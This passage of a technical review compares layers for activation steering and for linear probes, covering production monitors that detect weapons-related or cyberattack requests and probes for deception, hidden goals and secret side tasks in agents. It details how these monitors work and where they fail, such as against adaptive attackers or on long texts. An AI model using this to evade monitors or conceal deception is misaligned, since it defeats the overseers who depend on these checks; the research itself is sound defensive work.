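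Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the vectors it receives. Such a mismatch can occur at earlier layers but not at the last one, because the normalisation was trained on the last layer's vectors. A more likely cause is that the code applied the final normalisation twice. The Hugging Face library returns the last layer's vector with this normalisation already applied, so a program that treats every layer alike would apply it again.

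Normalising twice squares the gains, which can change the top token. Suppose h_L is (3, 1), the gains are 1 and 2, and the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the score for "cup" and the second as the score for "sink". Ignoring overall scale, normalising once gives (3, 2), so "cup" has the higher score, but normalising again gives (3, 4), which makes "sink" the top token.

Two other results fit this explanation. Billa measured how strongly a small random change to a layer's vector alters the logits. On arithmetic prompts, this sensitivity fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25. We would expect such a jump if normalisation had already shortened the last vector, because a given change turns a short vector further than a long one. In a Qwen model, the logit lens was only 0.2% accurate on geography at the last layer, while a tuned lens reached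 57.6%. Normalising the last vector twice could explain this gap, because the tuned lens applies a learned linear map, which can undo the extra set of gains.

Double normalisation is an inference from the published numbers, and some results fit it less well. The tuned lens did not remove the drop in Gemma, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the last layer had the highest accuracy for some families. Squaring the gains would do little harm in those two models if the gains are nearly equal. Rerunning the lens on the final block's plain output would settle the question.

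If the inference is right, it also affects the steering results at layer 25, because the steering vector there would come from normalised vectors and have the wrong scale for h_L. Billa's experiments would still show that layers 22 to 24 work better than the middle layers, but not that they work better than the last layer.

### Why the best layer differs between studies

The results may differ because the targets differ. Billa wanted the model to produce a particular word, and a nearly fixed change to the logits is enough for that. Sycophancy is a lasting trait expressed in different words in each conversation, so the vector has to be added early enough for later blocks to adapt it to the text.

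It matters whether the desired word is always the same, rather than how many words there are. Panickssery and colleagues also scored a single token, the letter A or B, but the matching letter changed from question to question. A fixed push towards "A" would help on some questions and hurt on others, so later blocks have to work out which letter fits.

The best layer to steer also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. If those tokens come before the answer, attention has to carry the vector's effect forward, which favours still earlier layers.

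| Study | Tokens that carry the vector | What counts as success | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Start of the prompt | Any word about weddings | 13% |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Image tokens | A description of another object | Early to middle |
| Panickssery and colleagues (7B model) | Everything after the question | A letter that varies by question | About 41% |
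| Billa | The prompt | One fixed word | 85% to 92% |

The four studies used different models and set the steering strength in different ways, so other explanations remain possible. A direct test would use one model, tune the strength at every layer, and compare steering towards a fixed word with steering towards a trait. Three other studies from 2026 provide partial tests.

### The best layer for each input

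Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found that no single layer suits all prompts for the same trait, so the target alone does not determine the best layer. They used 13 sets of questions about personality and AI risk, again with A and B as answers, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the log-odds of the matching letter rose, a slope they call steerability.

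The best layer for a single question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. For some questions it was near the start of the model, and for others near the end. Using the best layer for each question raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

Those gains require trying every layer on each question. To get some of the benefit without this search, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. With the type of vector that Panickssery and colleagues used, steering at the predicted layer raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). Much of the variation between questions is therefore hard to predict, at least from the training data they had.

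Fixed-layer steering also failed to shift the model in the intended direction on a substantial share of questions. In Llama, 75% of questions had positive steerability with one fixed layer, compared with 85% with the predicted layers. On a set of open-ended safety prompts, scored by comparing the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses, Llama's average steerability was −0.05 with a fixed layer and 0.86 with predicted layers.

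These results weaken any rule that assigns one depth to each kind of target, but part of the variation could come from the answer letters. If a vector added in the late layers makes the model favour "A", those layers will look best on questions where A is the answer that matches the trait, even if steering there doesn't affect the trait itself.

### Choosing layers by their geometry

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) selects layers without testing steering at any of them. It uses the pairs of examples from which the steering vector is computed. At each layer, it standardises the examples' vectors and subtracts the non-matching vector in each pair from the matching one. It then scores the layer by the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all these differences, and picks the layers with the highest scores.

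The score measures how much the differences vary and does not depend on their average, which is the steering vector. If the differences were single numbers, the values 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 would give a network of length 0.2, while 0, 2 and 4 would give a length of 4, although both sets average 2. LayerNavigator, an older method, would rank the first set higher because it ranks layers higher when the two groups are well separated and the differences agree.

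The researchers tested six personality traits with yes-or-no questions. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matched the trait when they steered one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
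| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

In the two larger Qwen models, steering had so little effect that a random layer did about as well as a chosen one. When one, two or three layers were steered, the version that uses only the differences' directions beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, but the main version won seven and lost seven. This weakens the argument that the lengths of the differences contain information that earlier methods miss. A selector that learns from trial runs at each layer averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long.

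Steering a trait does not always require the middle layers. In Qwen-3B, steering for conscientiousness at layers 21 to 23 gave a matching-answer probability of 51.6%, while steering at layers 33 to 35, at the end of the 36-layer model, gave 84.9%. The answer is a single token, but the matching token is "Yes" for half of the example pairs and "No" for the other half. In Llama-8B, steering for the same trait worked at layer 15 and made the answers worse at some other layers.

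A fixed change to the logits could still help if the model is biased towards one answer. Suppose the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" is −1 when "Yes" matches the trait and −5 when "No" does. The matching answers then have probabilities of 27% and 99%, for an average of 63%. Adding 3 to the logit of "Yes" makes both probabilities 88%. The model would seem more conscientious, although the vector had only corrected its bias towards "No".

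It is uncertain whether this happened in Qwen-3B. Nguyen and colleagues point out that averaging over equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" pairs cancels the difference between the two words, so the steering vector should contain little of it. Separate results for the two kinds of question would show whether both improved. Until those are available, the result is a good reason to search the last layers too, even when the target is a trait.

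### Separate layers for detection and steering

Probing and steering may also need different layers for the same behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose the layers for each separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For probing, they used the layer where a difference-of-means probe had the highest AUROC on held-out training examples. For steering, they used the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect.

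| Behaviour | Detection layer | AUROC | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| Recognising high stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For deception, detection worked about equally well at every layer from 11 to 20, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. For the other two behaviours, the best steering layers came about ten layers before the best detection layer. The researchers scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. This makes strengths comparable across layers, so the growing length of the vectors can't explain the gap.

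The design of the steering test may explain part of it. The model read a transcript followed by a question about whether the behaviour was present. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript and measured how far the answer shifted from "NO" to "YES". As with the image tokens, the answer could change only if later tokens attended to the steered ones, so steering at the last layers was almost bound to have little effect.

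They also had the model write replies while they steered the same layers, adding the vectors to both the prompt and the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. On new kinds of prompts, steering towards high stakes at strength 2 shifted the yes-or-no answer by more than the full gap between the two classes, but raised the replies' rating only from 1.7 to 2.4. For deception, ratings moved by at most 1.4 points.

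On new sycophancy prompts, the difference-of-means vector at a strength of 1 made the model less likely to call the transcript sycophantic, but the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.4. Coherence was 9.2 at a strength of 0.5 and 4.2 at a strength of 1. Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers using only the yes-or-no test, so other layers might change the model's own replies more reliably.

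## The case for reading several layers, and what working monitors do

If a monitor has to catch several kinds of behaviour, the best layer for one may be a poor choice for another. In the 32-layer model that Bajwa and Poesio studied, probes detected deception best at layer 12 and sycophancy best at layer 19. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's probes for self-harm posts worked best at or near the last layer of their models. A team that reads several layers doesn't have to guess the right depth for a new kind of misbehaviour.

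Several layers could also help with a single behaviour, because each layer gives its own imperfect measurement of it. Suppose that each of K layers separates two classes by d standard deviations, and that within a class the scores of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. The average of the K scores then separates the classes by

d_K = d · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

The table shows what this means for d = 2 and normally distributed scores.

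| Layers read | Correlation between layers | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.92 | 37% |
| Six | 0.9 | 0.93 | 41% |
| Six | 0.5 | 0.97 | 61% |

Reading several layers helps little if each reading leads to mostly the same mistakes. That seems likely for neighbouring layers, since the residual stream is a running sum and most of its content carries over from one layer to the next.

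### Ways to combine layers

Concatenation joins the vectors from K layers end to end and fits one linear probe to the result:

score = w · [h_1; h_2; …; h_K] + b = w_1 · h_1 + … + w_K · h_K + b

Here h_k is the vector at the k-th chosen layer and w_k is the part of w that applies to it. Because training sets all the weights together, the probe can learn to subtract one layer from another. The difference between layers 20 and 12 is what the blocks between them added. If a coordinate holds only noise at layer 12 and the same noise plus a useful signal at layer 20, a probe on either layer alone may do little better than guessing, but a probe on both can cancel the noise.

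Averaging fits a separate probe to each layer and takes the mean of their outputs:

score = (1/K) · Σ σ(w_k · h_k + b_k)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A team can train these probes one layer at a time, but a bad layer counts as much as a good one. Stacking corrects this by fitting a second logistic regression to the K scores, which adds only K + 1 numbers to learn.

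With attention across layers, the weight on each layer depends on the input. In its simplest form, the probe shrinks each vector with a matrix P, adds a learned vector e_k that identifies the layer, and computes

y_k = P h_k + e_k

a_k = exp(q · y_k) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

score = Σ_k a_k (v · y_k)

where q and v are learned vectors. Such a probe can rely on layer 12 for one text and layer 20 for another. The table gives the cost of reading six layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers, if P shrinks each vector to 256.

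| Method | Numbers to learn | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 24,577 | about 49,000 |
| Averaging | 24,582 | about 49,000 |
| Attention across layers | about 1.05 million | about 12.6 million |

All three take little compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that even a linear probe on 46 layers of this width needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

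Reading more layers makes training harder. In a 16-bit format, the vectors from all 61 layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up about 0.9 megabytes per token, so 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens would fill 87 terabytes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that saving and loading the vectors took far longer than computing them again, so they recommend recomputing them during training. A linear probe on all those layers would also have hundreds of thousands of weights, so it would overfit more easily.

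### How much the extra layers add

A comparison has to keep the token position, training data and type of probe the same to isolate the effect of extra layers. Sim and Park (2026) come close to this in *Geometry-Lite*. They used nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they took the vectors at the last token, before the model began to reply, then standardised them and fitted a penalised logistic regression to every layer. The "best single layer" is the one that did best on training examples set aside for validation, so it was not chosen by its test score.

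| Method | AUROC | Caught at 3% false positives | AUROC on a new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.933 | – | – |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| All layers, stacked logistic regressions | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| All layers, stacked differences of means | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |

Choosing the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by 0.008, and stacking all the layers added another 0.013. The type of probe mattered more than either change. Difference-of-means probes on every layer did worse than a single logistic regression on the last layer.

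The 8-point gain in detection is mostly the same improvement as the gain in AUROC, though it looks much larger because it is on a different scale. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.954 would correspond to detection rates of about 63% and 69%.

The last column matters more for a monitor that will be used on new kinds of prompts. It shows the results when Sim and Park trained on six collections and tested on the seventh. Stacking the logistic regressions raised the average AUROC by 0.047, though the gain varied from 0.013 on BeaverTails to 0.130 on WildJailbreak. Using every layer probably helps because the layer that works best on six collections is not always the best for the seventh.

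Sim and Park also compared features of the layer-by-layer scores. Summaries of how far a prompt fell on the unsafe side, and at how many layers, reached an AUROC of 0.954. Summaries of how the score moved towards the unsafe side from layer to layer reached only 0.900, and adding them to the others hardly helped. So for harmful prompts, the layers seem to provide mainly repeated measurements of one signal. This supports the averaging argument more than the idea that different signals appear at different depths. However, all seven collections test for harmful prompts, so the result does not show whether other targets, such as deception and sycophancy, need different layers.

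Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a more realistic monitor. They concatenated the vectors from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and trained a linear probe to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past a model's safeguards, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe did not flag it at any point. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. Adding layers also gives a probe more weights, which could explain part of the improvement.

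### Anthropic's monitors

An earlier Anthropic test, from 2025, favours the last layers more than one might expect. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large separate classifier. It compared linear probes with copies of the model's final layers retrained as classifiers. The researchers trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, scored them by detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The compute figures below are percentages of the main model's computation, and some are only illustrative.

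| Monitor | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Final layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

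They also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend. A classifier that retrains the last 16 layers starts from a vector 16 layers below the output, so starting there should have helped if the original layers above that point had lost important information about harm. In early experiments, linear probes also stayed accurate up to the final layer.

But retraining the final layer is different from putting a probe on its output. The retrained layer starts from the next-to-last layer's vectors, and its attention can collect information from every token. The researchers also added a question about whether the text was harmful and trained the layer to complete the answer. The test therefore shows that information about harm is still available near the end of the model, but it doesn't show that h_L is a good place to read it.

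Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a version of Anthropic's newer system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. When they ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that checks everything. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness.

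Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores. The same principle applies in the averaging formula. Probes on two layers of one model probably make more similar errors than a probe and a separately trained classifier do. Once a probe reads several layers, adding a different kind of monitor may therefore help more than adding another layer.

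### Google's monitor for Gemini

A probe on one layer can also work well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same texts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. Google drew on these findings for the monitors it now runs on Gemini.

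We can't tell from the Google and Anthropic results whether one layer is better than many, because the two companies used different models, training data and probes, and looked for different harms. Anthropic's probe was linear and also read the model's replies, while Google's best probes were small neural networks that read only prompts. Kramár and colleagues kept the layer fixed and focused on long texts, where probes trained on short prompts often failed.

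Much of that problem comes from how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and ten in a row have a harm score of 1 while the rest have a score of 0. The average is 0.01, which is hard to tell from noise. The moving average in the 2025 Anthropic test instead updates

m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_{t−1}

where s_t is the score of token t, and takes the highest value of m_t. In the example this is 0.999, while a single stray token with a score of 1 would produce only 0.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the two probes in the same way and changed only this step. The change took the probe from worse than their smallest classifier to better than one with more than three times the computation. This is a clean comparison, and it shows that the way a probe combines tokens can have a large effect even when the layer stays the same.

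Attention over tokens can fail on long texts too. If one harmful token has an attention score of 5 and every other token has 0, the harmful token gets 60% of the weight among 100 others but only 1.5% among 10,000. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this by taking the highest value instead of a weighted average:

score = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

where y_t is the vector of token t after a small neural network has processed it, and each v_h is a learned direction. On long prompts it was more accurate than the older designs they tested. Training on long prompts directly could achieve similar results, but it cost over ten times as much. None of these probes did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

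How a probe learns from its labels also matters, because a label usually covers a whole exchange, even if the first half is harmless. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight to positions with high scores, so the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty. Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

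Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, use probes that summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layer summaries. These probes beat the method of Hu and colleagues, which reads only the logits for the first token of a reply. This is some evidence against relying on the output alone, but the two methods read different tokens as well as different layers, and the largest probe has up to 35 million parameters.

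### Detecting deception

Probes for deception have also worked well on a single layer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues read layer 22 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

The single-layer probe in AgentDecept, by contrast, missed most false claims at a false-positive rate of 1% per turn. Zhang and colleagues scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token, so an honest transcript with thousands of tokens had many chances to produce a false alarm. They also tested a monitor that added probes for concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of the three probes crossed its threshold. Including these two categories added only two deceptive transcripts to the 37 with false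 claims, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the share caught fell from 100% to 74.4%. This is probably because each probe needs a stricter threshold when three of them split the same allowance of false alarms. Separate alarms on every layer would cause the same problem, so it's usually better to combine the layers' scores first and then set one threshold.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI ran the largest test of probes that read several layers, reported in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. They trained four kinds of probe on six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% depth. They then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a second task.

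After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

The table shows the share of steps the probes caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, counting every step from the start of the secret task. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, so the shares may be slightly too high.

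| Probe | Tokens read | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six linear probes | Last one | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Average of six small neural networks | Last one | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Concatenated layers, with the mean and covariance over tokens | Final question and answer | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Attention across tokens and layers | Final question and answer | 61.2% | 29.9% |

No method of combining layers was best for both models. On Kimi K3, the probes that read only the last token did badly. In BashArena, a similar benchmark based on system administration, their AUROCs were between 0.73 and 0.85, while those of the other two probes were between 0.97 and 0.99. Size does not explain the gap, because the six neural networks together have about 11 million parameters, more than either of the better probes. The better probes read more tokens and process the six layers jointly instead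 of averaging separate scores, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

It also doesn't show which layers were necessary, since all four probes read the same six. According to the appendices, Hollinsworth and colleagues planned to drop any layer whose probe had a training loss above 0.6, where guessing gives 0.69. The worst layer had a loss of 0.51, so false statements were readable at every depth tested from 30% to 90%, at least on the training examples.

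Other comparisons in the study keep the layers fixed and change something else.

| What changed | Largest change in AUROC | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the added question | 0.33 (Qwen3.5-2B) | At most 0.06 in Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters |
| Training examples, from 39,000 to 153,000 | 0.175 (neural networks on Kimi K3) | At most 0.026 for the other probes and models |

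For comparison, using all the layers instead of the best one raised AUROC by 0.013 in Sim and Park's main test and by 0.047 on new collections of prompts. The largest effect of training data is uncertain because it comes from a single random sample of 39,000 examples. But a team could gain more by testing different questions than by adding layers, especially for small models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case like the earlier example of two agents that both answer "No" when only one is lying. They took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one had been trained to pursue it. Their attention probe told the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

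Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the same kind of probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, and so did a method that needs only the output. This method compares the logits of "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the logit method caught 39%. A direct question can evidently bring information about a lie into the last layer, as it did with information about harmful prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In SHADE-Arena, though, the best probe for each of the three largest agents caught more steps at a 1% false-positive rate than the logit method did.
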